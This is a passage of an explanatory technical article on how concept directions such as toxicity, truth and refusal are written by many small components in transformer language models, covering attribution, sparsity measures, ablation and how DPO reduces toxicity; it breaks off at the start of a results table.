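# Concept directions written by many small contributors in language models

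## How a concept direction is written and traced

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and they have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. For example, the points for a large set of toxic comments are separated from those for a set of harmless ones along some direction, and a new comment's position along that direction is a decent guide to whether it is toxic. Similar directions exist for the sentiment of a review, the truth of a simple factual statement, and whether a chat model will refuse a request.

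Such a line is easy to find but harder to explain, because separating the clouds shows only that the information is present. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, call this kind of evidence diagnostic rather than mechanistic because it doesn't identify which computations inside the network produced the separation. Tracing a concept direction means finding those computations. The usual tracing method often finds thousands of parts scattered over many layers, each making a small contribution, instead of a few identifiable ones.

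### The residual stream as a sum

Concept directions can be traced because each part of a transformer adds its output to a running vector. Each token position has one such vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token). Every layer contains two sublayers, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and each computes a vector from the current stream and adds it to the stream. A later sublayer can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this picture and reported hints that some neurons remove information this way, with output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights.

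An attention block can be divided further into heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. It takes a weighted average of transformed stream vectors from the current and earlier tokens, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at the current token. Standard descriptions stack the heads' results and multiply them by one large matrix, which hides the fact that the heads' contributions add. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives the same result as a sum of vectors, one from each head.

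An MLP block's output is a sum over neurons. Neuron $i$ has input weights $k_i$ and output weights $v_i$, called its write vector, both fixed after training. It takes the dot product of $k_i$ with the stream, applies a nonlinear function to get an activation $m_i$, and adds $m_i v_i$ to the stream. The activation, which can be negative, sets the size and sign of what the neuron adds, but the neuron always writes along the same axis. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, give this decomposition and note that it also holds for the gated MLPs of newer models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral, where only the formula for the activation is more complicated.

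Put together, the stream at one token position after layer $L$ is

$$x_L = e + \sum_{\ell \le L}\sum_{h} a_{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell \le L}\sum_{i} m_{\ell,i}\, v_{\ell,i}$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_{\ell,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and the last sum runs over all the neurons. (Some models also add constant bias vectors, which behave like extra fixed terms.) Any unit that adds something to the stream, whether a head, a neuron or a whole sublayer, counts as a component.

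The last sum is very long. Elhage and colleagues estimate that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is 100 times its number of dimensions. For a stream of 4,000 dimensions, that makes 400,000 neuron terms.

The sum is an exact record of one run, but removing a term from it does not predict what the network would have computed without that component. This is because each term is a nonlinear function of the terms before it, a point central to the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Some models also normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream. Each neuron's term is then scaled by a factor that depends on the whole block, so the neuron's own activation and weights alone no longer determine the term's size.

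### Two ways to get a direction

One common way to find a concept direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier with one weight per stream dimension. Researchers collect stream vectors from texts with and without the concept and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{concept} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

agrees with the labels as well as possible, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted $w$ is the concept direction. For toxicity, Yang and colleagues trained probes on the Jigsaw collection of 561,808 online comments, using the final-layer stream averaged over all tokens of a comment, and reached more than 91% accuracy on held-out comments in each of four models. They also checked that the direction does something. Subtracting a multiple of $w$ from the stream while Llama-3.1-8B generated text brought the average toxicity score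 of its output down from 0.496 to 0.335.

The other way needs no training. Average the stream vectors over the inputs with the concept, average them over the inputs without it, and subtract:

$$r = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

This is the difference-in-means direction, and the length of $r$ is the distance between the two class averages. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed this direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and for each of the fixed template tokens that follow the instruction. They then used held-out prompts to pick one of these candidate vectors.

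A mean difference and a probe rarely give the same vector, because the mean difference depends only on the centres of the two clouds, while the probe also takes account of their scatter. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, consider a network that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another that is not perpendicular to it. If the training statements vary in that property independently of their truth, logistic regression, the standard way to fit a probe, tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference, while the mean difference stays on it. In their experiments, mean-difference probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression and had more causal influence on the model's answers.

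Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the relation down exactly. Multiply the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$, which records how the examples scatter around their own class average, and the result is Fisher's linear discriminant,

$$w_{\text{LDA}} \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}).$$

If the two clouds are Gaussian and have the same shape, no linear score separates them better than the discriminant. Replacing $\Sigma_W$ with $\Sigma_W + \lambda I$ gives a direction close to the discriminant when $\lambda$ is small and the mean difference when $\lambda$ is very large. In tests on three chat models, for truthfulness and for sentiment, the setting that best changed the model's behaviour was nearer the mean difference than the setting that best detected the concept. *Shaping & Monitoring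 Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the mean difference a pattern. The distinction matters for tracing because a filter can put heavy weight on dimensions that the concept hardly moves, purely to cancel noise.

### Scoring each component

Let $u$ be the concept direction, rescaled to length one. The dot product $u \cdot x_L$ is the projection of the stream, that is, how far along the direction it lies. A dot product distributes over addition, so the long sum for $x_L$ turns directly into a long sum of plain numbers:

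$$u \cdot x_L = u \cdot e + \sum_{\ell,h} u \cdot a_{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell,i} m_{\ell,i}\,(u \cdot v_{\ell,i})$$

Each number on the right is one component's direct feature attribution. With the embedding's number included, they sum exactly to the projection. A neuron's score is its activation times its write vector's alignment with the direction, so a neuron can score high with a large activation and a weakly aligned write vector, or with a small activation and a fully aligned one.

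Arditi and colleagues scored heads and MLP blocks against the refusal direction in this way, and Yang and colleagues scored single neurons against their toxicity probe. The technique comes from direct logit attribution, which *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes as projecting each component's output onto the direction the model uses to score a particular next token. Using a concept direction instead lets researchers study concepts that never reach the output. Palit and colleagues give the example of a neutrally worded harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may correctly predict "removed" as the next word, but analyzing that prediction does not directly explain how the network registered the quotation's toxicity.

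One more step is usually necessary. Some components write along $u$ on every input, concept or no concept, and such a component adds a lot to the projection while doing nothing to tell the two classes apart. The contrast form removes it. Average a component's output $o_c$ over the concept inputs and over the rest, and project the difference:

$$C_c = u \cdot (\bar{o}_c^{\,+} - \bar{o}_c^{\,-})$$

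For a neuron, this difference is $(\bar{m}_i^{+} - \bar{m}_i^{-})(u \cdot v_i)$. Biases cancel, and so does the embedding if the position holds the same token in every prompt, as the template tokens after an instruction do. The contributions now add up to $u \cdot (\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})$. This total is the distance between the two class averages if $u$ is the difference-in-means direction. If $u$ comes from a probe, the total is the gap between the average probe scores, up to a factor set by the probe's length. Yang and colleagues instead compare the same neuron before and after fine-tuning, on the same prompts, so their table breaks down what the training changed.

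### A worked example

In this example, the stream has three dimensions, and one head and three neurons write to it. The embedding is $(1, 0, 0)$ on all inputs. The second and third columns of the table give each component's mean output on the concept inputs and on the other inputs. Each neuron's output is written as its activation times its write vector.

Summing those two columns gives $\mu^{+} = (3, 1.5, -2)$ and $\mu^{-} = (0, -2.5, -2)$. The difference is $(3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5, so the unit direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The remaining columns are dot products with $u$, and the last is the first projection minus the second.

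| Component | Concept inputs | Other inputs | Projection, concept | Projection, other | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Head | (2, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 2.8 | 0.8 | +2.0 |
| Neuron A | 2.5 × (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 × (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| Neuron B | 0 × (−1, −2, 0) | 1 × (−1, −2, 0) | 0.0 | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| Neuron C | 3 × (0, −1, −1) | 2 × (0, −1, −1) | −2.4 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
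| Total | (3, 1.5, −2) | (0, −2.5, −2) | 3.0 | −2.0 | +5.0 |

The contributions sum to 5, as they must. Neuron B makes the largest contribution, although it is inactive whenever the concept is present, because it pushes the stream backwards on all other inputs and so increases the difference between the two groups. Neuron C is the most active of the three on concept inputs but works against the direction. A search for neurons that fire on the concept would have found A and C but missed B.

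### Changing a component to see what happens

A table like this describes runs that have already happened. Finding out whether anything depends on a component requires an experiment. The standard experiments replace the component's output partway through a run, then let the rest of the network continue with the new value. Ablation uses a fixed value, and activation patching uses the value the same component had in another run.

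The choice of fixed value can change the result. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the component's average over a dataset as slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. For example, neuron B's activation is already zero on the concept inputs, so setting it to zero there changes nothing, which would suggest that the largest contributor is irrelevant. Setting it to its average over both classes, 0.5, lowers the projection on concept inputs by 1.1. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation removes whatever varies across the chosen inputs and keeps what is constant, so a researcher can isolate one narrow task while leaving general grammar processing intact. Resample ablation, which inserts the component's value from a randomly chosen other input,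 shares that property. However, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that the two methods can give different results in a nonlinear network, because mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many separate insertions.

Marks and Tegmark used patching on LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model two labelled examples, followed by the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and asked for its label. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the claim true. They stored the stream vectors from the Toronto run, reran the Chicago prompt, and swapped in one stored vector at a time (one token position, one layer), recording how far each swap moved the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Three clusters of vectors mattered. One probably encodes the city, and one encodes the model's answer. The third lies over the end of the statement and its closing punctuation,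 and they looked for a truth direction there. The experiment patched the whole stream, so it located the signal but didn't show which heads or neurons had written it. Patching single components is a way to look for them.

Each intervention requires its own run of the model, while a single run gives every entry in the attribution table. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, the natural procedure is to compute attributions first and then ablate or patch the neurons with the largest ones. This works well if some neurons have much larger attributions than the rest.

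### The long table

Often no small group of neurons dominates. Nearly every active neuron contributes at least slightly to $u$, since a write vector is almost never exactly perpendicular to it, and these small contributions frequently make up much of the total. Yang and colleagues studied the use of direct preference optimization, a fine-tuning method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, to make models less toxic. The 256 neurons whose write vectors lay closest to the toxicity probe accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction, depending on the model, while activations shifted slightly across all the MLP neurons.

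Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, found that only 3 to 10 attention heads were enough to strengthen or suppress each concept they examined. They ranked heads by the cosine similarity between head output and concept vector, which ignores the size of the output, and they left neurons out of the ranking. Their short lists and the long neuron tables therefore measure different things.

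There are three possible explanations for the long tables. First, the attribution may be miscounting. It credits whichever component adds the signal to the stream, but that component may only be aggregating or amplifying something computed upstream, a problem Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn about in *Weight Patching* for activation-based methods in general. Second, the network may be using superposition, in which many features share the same neurons in different combinations, so that one feature looks like thousands of small entries when counted in neurons. Third, the computation may really be divided among many components, each doing a small part of the work, in which case a better method would not shorten the table.

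## Measuring how widely the writing is spread

Calling a concept direction diffuse is a claim about the list of its components' contributions, $c_1, \dots, c_N$. Researchers summarise such lists in several ways, and for the same list one summary can give a count of a few dozen components and another a count of tens of thousands.

### The common summaries

The net contribution is the signed sum, and the gross contribution is the sum of sizes:

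$$S = \sum_i c_i \qquad\qquad G = \sum_i |c_i|$$

The net is the actual gap along the direction. The gross also counts movement that other components undo, so it is never smaller than the size of the net. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, call the ratio $G/|S|$ the cancellation. It equals 1 when every component pushes the same way, and it grows as the positive and negative totals come closer to offsetting each other. In the previous section's table, the net was 5.0 and the gross 6.6, so the cancellation was 1.3. The net doesn't show how much the components opposed each other, the gross doesn't show the sign of the result, and neither shows how many components contributed.

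A top-$k$ share does involve a count. Sort the contributions from most positive to most negative, add up the first $k$, and divide by the net:

$$T_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_{(i)}$$

The smallest $k$ with $T_k \ge 0.8$ is the fewest components whose contributions add up to at least 80% of the net total. Both numbers exclude every contribution below the cut, including all the negative ones, which are last in the list.

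The participation ratio uses the whole list:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i |c_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

If $k$ components contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the ratio is exactly $k$, so it works as an effective number of contributors. For the small table it is 3.6 out of 4. The denominator squares the entries, so a few large ones dominate it. If one neuron contributes 100 and 10,000 others contribute 0.01 each, the ratio is only about 4, although the 10,000 supply half the gross.

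Two other quantities with the same name count dimensions of the residual stream, whereas the ratio above counts writers. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computes one from the squared coordinates of a concept vector and finds medians in the hundreds at middle layers. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) computes the other from the variances of the residual stream, where it gives the number of equally active dimensions.

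The Gini coefficient comes from the study of income inequality. Sort the sizes from smallest to largest, $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(N)}$, and compute

$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{a_{(k)}}{G}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all components contribute equally and close to 1 when one component contributes everything. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, and only the Gini had all six. As two of these properties require, the Gini stays the same when the whole list is duplicated and rises when components that contribute nothing are added. The participation ratio doubles in the first case and stays the same in the second. The Gini therefore depends on whether a researcher includes neurons that never fire on the chosen prompts.

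Published Gini values are also computed from different inputs. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) uses the absolute values of all the attributions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which measures how strongly a learned feature affects each word in the vocabulary, uses only the top $k$ scores and so leaves out the tail of smaller ones.

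### Ten thousand neurons

For example, a diffuse direction might have 10,000 contributions drawn from a bell curve with mean 0.003 and standard deviation 0.05. The net is about $10{,}000 \times 0.003 = 30$. The contributions' average absolute value is about $0.05\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.04$, so the gross is about 400, with 215 from positive contributions and 185 from negative ones. The sum of squares is about 25, so the participation ratio is $400^2/25 \approx 6{,}400$.

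The next table compares this list with two variations. One has the same spread but a mean of zero, so the neurons have no systematic tendency to write the concept. The other keeps the sizes and makes every sign positive.

| Measure | Mean 0.003 | Mean 0 | All positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 30 | 0, give or take 5 | 400 |
| Gross | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Participation ratio | 6,400 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
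| Gini | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Sum of the top 250 | 30 | 29 | 32 |
| Fewest to reach 80% of the net | 190 | no stable value | 5,000 |

The participation ratio and the Gini coefficient do not capture the differences between the columns, because both ignore signs. Adding 30,000 silent neurons to the model would raise the Gini from 0.41 to 0.85 without changing what the active neurons do.

### Why 250 neurons seem to be enough

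In the first column, the top 250 neurons sum to 30, the entire net. But they sum to 29 even when the mean is zero and there is no signal, because any list this long and noisy has large values at the upper end of its bell curve. Reporting only the top-$k$ share could therefore make the signal look like a compact circuit, with 2.5% of the neurons accounting for 100% of it.

The other 9,750 neurons add about 185 in the positive direction and 185 in the negative, which cancel. The next 333 neurons in the ranking also sum to 30, and the positive neurons as a whole divide into seven separate groups that each supply the full net sum. The only reason to call the first group the circuit is that it comes first in the ranking.

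The choice of denominator makes a similar difference in real models. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, scored neurons and attention channels (single coordinates inside a head) by their push towards the next token in a model built like GPT-2 small. For the median prediction, it took 53 of the 46,080 components to reach 90% of the net total, 11,974 to reach 90% of the positive contributions alone, and 23,971 to reach 90% of the gross total.

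Oskin argues that the net is the right denominator because the opposing writes maintain the residual stream rather than form a competing circuit. Two observations support this view. Removing the top 128 components changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random ones changed at most 5%. The count of 53 is also too small to result from ranking alone, since a normal distribution with the same number of components and the same cancellation would need roughly 290. The model's contributions have a heavier upper tail than that distribution.

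More than one small set of components can produce the same prediction. Oskin searched for sets that reproduce the predicted token when every other component at that position is set to zero, and the median set had eight components. The eight highest-scoring components reproduced the token on only 7% of predictions. Searches from two different starting points gave sets that overlapped modestly, and a fifth of the pairs shared no components.

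One quick check is to rank the neurons by contribution on half of the prompts, then add up the top 250 neurons' contributions on the other half. If the spread of 0.05 were entirely sampling noise, the total would be about 0.75. If the spread were entirely stable, the total would be 30 again, and the top neurons would be reliable contributors, though still not a separate group.

### What chance alone produces

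Even a neuron unrelated to the concept contributes something. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.02 at a stream width of 2,304. A neuron with a random write vector therefore contributes about 0.02 times its activation change times the length of its write vector. The example's spread of 0.05 corresponds to a typical product of 2.4 for those last two factors.

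If contributions have random signs, the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. For 10,000 of them it is $0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5$. A net contribution of 30 is six standard deviations from zero, far too much for chance, so the neurons must be systematically biased towards the direction. This bias is too small to see in any single neuron. About 52% of the neurons contribute positively instead of 50%, and the largest contribution is about 0.2, less than 1% of the net. If every activation change has the same size, the bias corresponds to an average cosine of 0.00125, about a sixteenth of the random scatter in the cosines.

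The comparison rests on two assumptions. The first is that neurons contribute independently. If they came in groups of ten whose members always wrote the same amount, the standard deviation of the net would be about 16 rather than 5, and a net of 30 would be unremarkable.

The second assumption is that the direction was chosen without reference to the writes under test. It fails for a difference-in-means direction, which is the rescaled sum of all the writes, so their net along it is positive by construction. Ten thousand random vectors of length 2.4 have a net of about 240 along the direction of their own sum, not 5. The baseline of 5 suits cases where the direction was chosen first, such as scoring the changes made by fine-tuning against a probe fitted to the original model.

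### Tests of behaviour

The measures so far describe how far the stream moves along a direction. Whether the model's behaviour depends on few or many components is a question for ablation. Let $m$ be a score for the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". For a set of components $C$, let $m(C)$ be the score when researchers mean-ablate everything outside $C$, $m(M)$ the score of the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with everything ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the definitions

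$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the complement, meaning every component outside $C$. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is the good result. High faithfulness shows that the set is sufficient for the behaviour. A low score for the complement shows that the model can't manage without the set.

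Completeness also has an older, stricter meaning, which *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes as the requirement that a circuit contain every part that affects the behaviour in any ablated version of the model. The direct test is to ablate random subsets and check that the circuit and the full model still behave alike. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that this test is unreliable with too few samples, and instead removes the circuit and measures the damage.

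A circuit can pass both tests without being unique. If behaviour were proportional to the projection, the top 250 neurons of the invented list would have a faithfulness of 1 and their complement would score 0, and the same would hold for each of the other six groups. A random control wouldn't expose the problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts a circuit as necessary only to the extent that ablating it hurts accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and mix of component types. The top 250 would pass easily, because a random 250 neurons contribute about 0.75 out of 30. Searching for a second sufficient set that shares no members with the first would reveal the redundancy.

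Both scores can also be low. *Query Circuits* (2025) points out that this means only that neither the set nor its complement can reproduce the behaviour alone.

Behaviour can depend on far fewer components than the attribution is spread over, because behaviour often has a threshold. Suppose a model refuses a request only when the projection gap is above 20. Ablating the top 70 neurons of the invented list would lower the gap from 30 to 20 and stop the refusals, but the other 9,930 contributions would be as spread out as before. Something similar appears in real models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses how four models handle the concept of being alive. The circuits that suffice for the behaviour are often large and distributed, yet ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. For refusal, *Component and Dimension Sparsity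 in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports sets of sublayers that supply only 50–63% of the direction but reproduce at least 88% of the effect of steering with it.

Ablation can also understate a component's contribution. When Oskin removed top-ranked components, the predicted token's score fell by only 42–50% of the amount expected from their attributions, because the remaining components partly compensated for the loss.

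A single faithfulness score depends on the size of the set, so researchers usually plot faithfulness against size and summarise the curve. One benchmark uses the area under the curve. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, identify two flaws in that summary. Faithfulness can exceed 1, so an overshoot at one size can hide a failure at another. The area also uses a linear scale, so large circuits dominate it, and even a random ordering scores about 0.25. They propose compactness instead, which measures how often the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale. Compactness gives small circuits more weight but misses partial effects that don't change the answer.

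### Why counts in different units don't compare

Suppose the 10,000 neurons belong to 25 MLP blocks of 400 neurons each, and a researcher scores whole blocks. Each block's contribution is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and these sums have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The net is still 30, but the gross drops from 400 to about 33 because most of the cancelling now happens inside the blocks. The participation ratio is about 18. Reaching 80% of the net takes about 12 blocks, half of the total, so the writing looks more spread out than it did at the neuron level, where it took 190 neurons, or 2%.

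Splitting a component into parts leaves the net unchanged and never lowers the gross, because the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They split each neuron's effect on the output first by its connections to the next layer, and then by the full paths through the later layers. Cancellation was about three times larger for paths than for connections, and the result held for three networks trained from different random starting points.

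Percentages are also hard to compare because the totals differ so much. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A circuit containing 10% of a model therefore has 23 to 119 units if the units are heads and blocks, and roughly 23,000 to 35,000 if they are neurons. Liu and colleagues found that reaching half of a network's output took close to 10% of the neurons in a layer but less than 0.1% of the paths, and they concluded that computation is sparser at the level of paths. In absolute numbers the order could well be reversed. Their network had 128 neurons per layer and more than a billion paths, so 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons, while 0.1% of the paths is more than a million.

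Studies vary the criterion as well as the unit they count. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), patching 11 MLP blocks gives 95% of the effect of patching all of them. Keeping about 1% of the neurons (4,587) and ablating the rest is enough for an 80% success rate, and roughly 700 of those neurons supply 80% of the direct effect on the output. All three counts describe the same computation, but the first is based on the effect of patching, the second on the success rate and the third on the direct effect on the output.

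The count also depends on how many inputs are averaged, even when the unit and criterion are fixed. A neuron that adds 0.1 on half of the concept prompts and subtracts 0.1 on the other half averages zero, so it adds nothing to a gross total computed from averages. *RACE* (2026) penalises such sign changes when scoring neurons. Li and Subramani found that with one gradient-based attribution method, a median of 89% of the heads and blocks in a prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's prompts. The figure for neurons was 4%, so a list of neurons that accounts for one prompt is a poor guide to the neurons that matter for another.

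## Toxicity: small shifts spread over the MLP neurons

Training can make a language model much less toxic. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) attributed the change to a few neurons that promote toxicity and become less active after training. Yang and colleagues, including Lee, later tested that explanation on four models and found that it accounts for only part of the change.

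Both groups trained their models with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $w$ with a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, training lowers

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid w)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one does. Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2's ordinary continuation served as the preferred text. For the rejected text they used a toxicity probe to push the same model towards toxic wording.

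### A few neurons that fall quiet

Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7B. They ranked all MLP neurons by the cosine similarity between their write vectors and the toxicity probe, and kept the top 128. Many of these write vectors raise the probability of swear words and insults. One of the most toxic is neuron 770 in layer 19 of GPT-2. Subtracting a scaled copy of its write vector from the final stream lowered the average toxicity score of the output from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe itself lowered the score to 0.245, and DPO lowered it to 0.208.

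DPO barely changed the weights. Every parameter tensor, including the toxic write vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons nevertheless activated less. In GPT-2, training shifted the residual stream that reaches them, so it matched their input weights less often.

That move came from many earlier neurons whose write vectors had rotated slightly, most of them against the direction of the move. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation, so a write vector that opposes the move gives the stream a small push along it. Together, these pushes carried the stream away from the toxic neurons. Llama-2 didn't show this pattern. Its MLPs multiply each neuron's signal by a gate, and after DPO both the gates and the signals of the toxic neurons were smaller.

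Lee and colleagues then tried to undo the effect of DPO. Multiplying the input weights of seven toxic neurons in GPT-2 by ten brought the toxicity score back to 0.458, slightly above the 0.453 it had before DPO. In Llama-2, forcing eight gates open raised the score from 0.138 to 0.217, about a third of the way back to the original 0.359. These results show that the toxic neurons can still make the output toxic when strongly activated. They are weaker evidence that DPO worked by reducing these neurons' activations, since a tenfold boost would increase the activations whatever DPO had done.

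### Patching the toxic neurons

The more direct test is to quiet only the toxic neurons and see how much toxicity disappears. Yang and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, which have between 98,304 and 458,752 MLP neurons. They first scored every neuron by how much less it writes along the toxicity probe after DPO:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}} v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}} v_i^{\text{dpo}}\right)\cdot u$$

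A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron's projection fell. The activations are averages over 20 generated tokens for each of 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke very toxic continuations. To test a set of neurons, they took the original model, set those neurons to their average activation after DPO, and scored the new output with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. (Lee and colleagues used a different classifier, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.)

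Patching the 256 neurons best aligned with the probe reproduced 23.9% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 3.1% in Llama, 2.5% in Gemma and 16.5% in Mistral. Keeping only the neurons with a toxic word among the ten tokens nearest their write vector left 59 in GPT-2, 7 in Llama, 3 in Gemma and 14 in Mistral. Patching these reproduced 19.7%, 2.0%, 0.4% and 0.6% of the reduction, respectively. The toxic-neuron account therefore fits GPT-2 best, the only model that both papers studied, and there the 59 neurons produced most of the reduction that the 256 did.

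A quarter is still a large share for 256 neurons, which make up 0.26% of GPT-2's neurons and 0.06% of Mistral's. On average, each has roughly 90 times its proportional share of the effect in GPT-2 and 300 times in Mistral, but together they leave most of the reduction unexplained.

The share also depends on the method, and two earlier versions of the study give very different numbers. In *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, ablating the most toxic neurons accounted for 31.8% of the reduction in the classifier's toxicity score. In *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO*, which used projections onto the probe, damped toxic neurons accounted for 4.9% of the movement along it. The percentages measure different quantities, and ablation probably also explains part of the gap because it switches a neuron off, whereas DPO only turns it down.

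### Half the neurons move the wrong way

After DPO, 58% of GPT-2's neurons wrote less along the toxicity probe, as did 53% of Llama's and 52% of Gemma's and Mistral's. The rest wrote more. Within each layer the two groups nearly cancelled, so the net change was much smaller than the gross change. The net change was negligible in roughly the first ten layers and tended to grow with depth.

If neurons moved independently, even Gemma's excess over one half would be 17 standard deviations from chance. But neurons in the same layer all take the same residual stream as input, so the true significance is much lower.

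Another figure in the same paper makes the drift look less organised. It correlates the change in each neuron's activation with the neuron's alignment to the probe. Training that damped toxic neurons and boosted their opposites would produce a correlation, but the measured values are between 0.001 and 0.004. With this many neurons, those values are 0.7 to 2 standard errors from zero, and only Mistral's passes the usual 5% threshold. Yang and colleagues call the shifts largely random.

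The models do become less toxic, so the net reduction has to come from somewhere. One candidate is the tail. Most activations barely moved, but a minority moved a great deal, and a few large, well-placed shifts could supply much of the net while leaving the overall correlation near zero. Another is a general rise or fall in activations, which a correlation ignores because it subtracts the averages. A third is the rotation of write vectors that Lee and colleagues described. The score splits exactly into two parts:

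$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}}\right) v_i^{\text{pre}}\cdot u \;+\; m_i^{\text{dpo}}\left(v_i^{\text{pre}} - v_i^{\text{dpo}}\right)\cdot u$$

The correlation concerns only the first part, and so does patching, which changes activations but not weights. Yang and colleagues treat the second part as negligible because the write vectors kept a cosine of 0.99. It may not be negligible for a neuron whose activation moved by less than 1%, which is a typical shift in Llama.

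### The four groups

Yang and colleagues then sorted into four groups all the neurons whose projection had fallen. The groups depend on whether the write vector points towards toxicity (T) or away from it (A), and whether the average activation before DPO was positive (P) or negative (N). The last four columns of the table give each group's share of these neurons.

| Group | Write vector | Activation before | Change with DPO | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
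|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | towards toxicity | positive | falls | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| TN | towards toxicity | negative | falls further | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| AP | away from toxicity | positive | rises further | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| AN | away from toxicity | negative | rises | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

Only TP neurons fit the account in which toxic neurons become less active. An AN neuron has a negative activation and a write vector that points away from toxicity, so it adds a little toxicity in the original model. It adds less as its activation rises towards zero. Some of the write vectors that point away from toxicity decode to swear words when their sign is reversed. About half of the neurons have negative activations in the three larger models, and 87% do in GPT-2.

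Patching all four groups at once gave the scores below. The last row shows the opposite experiment, which patched every neuron whose projection had risen.

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
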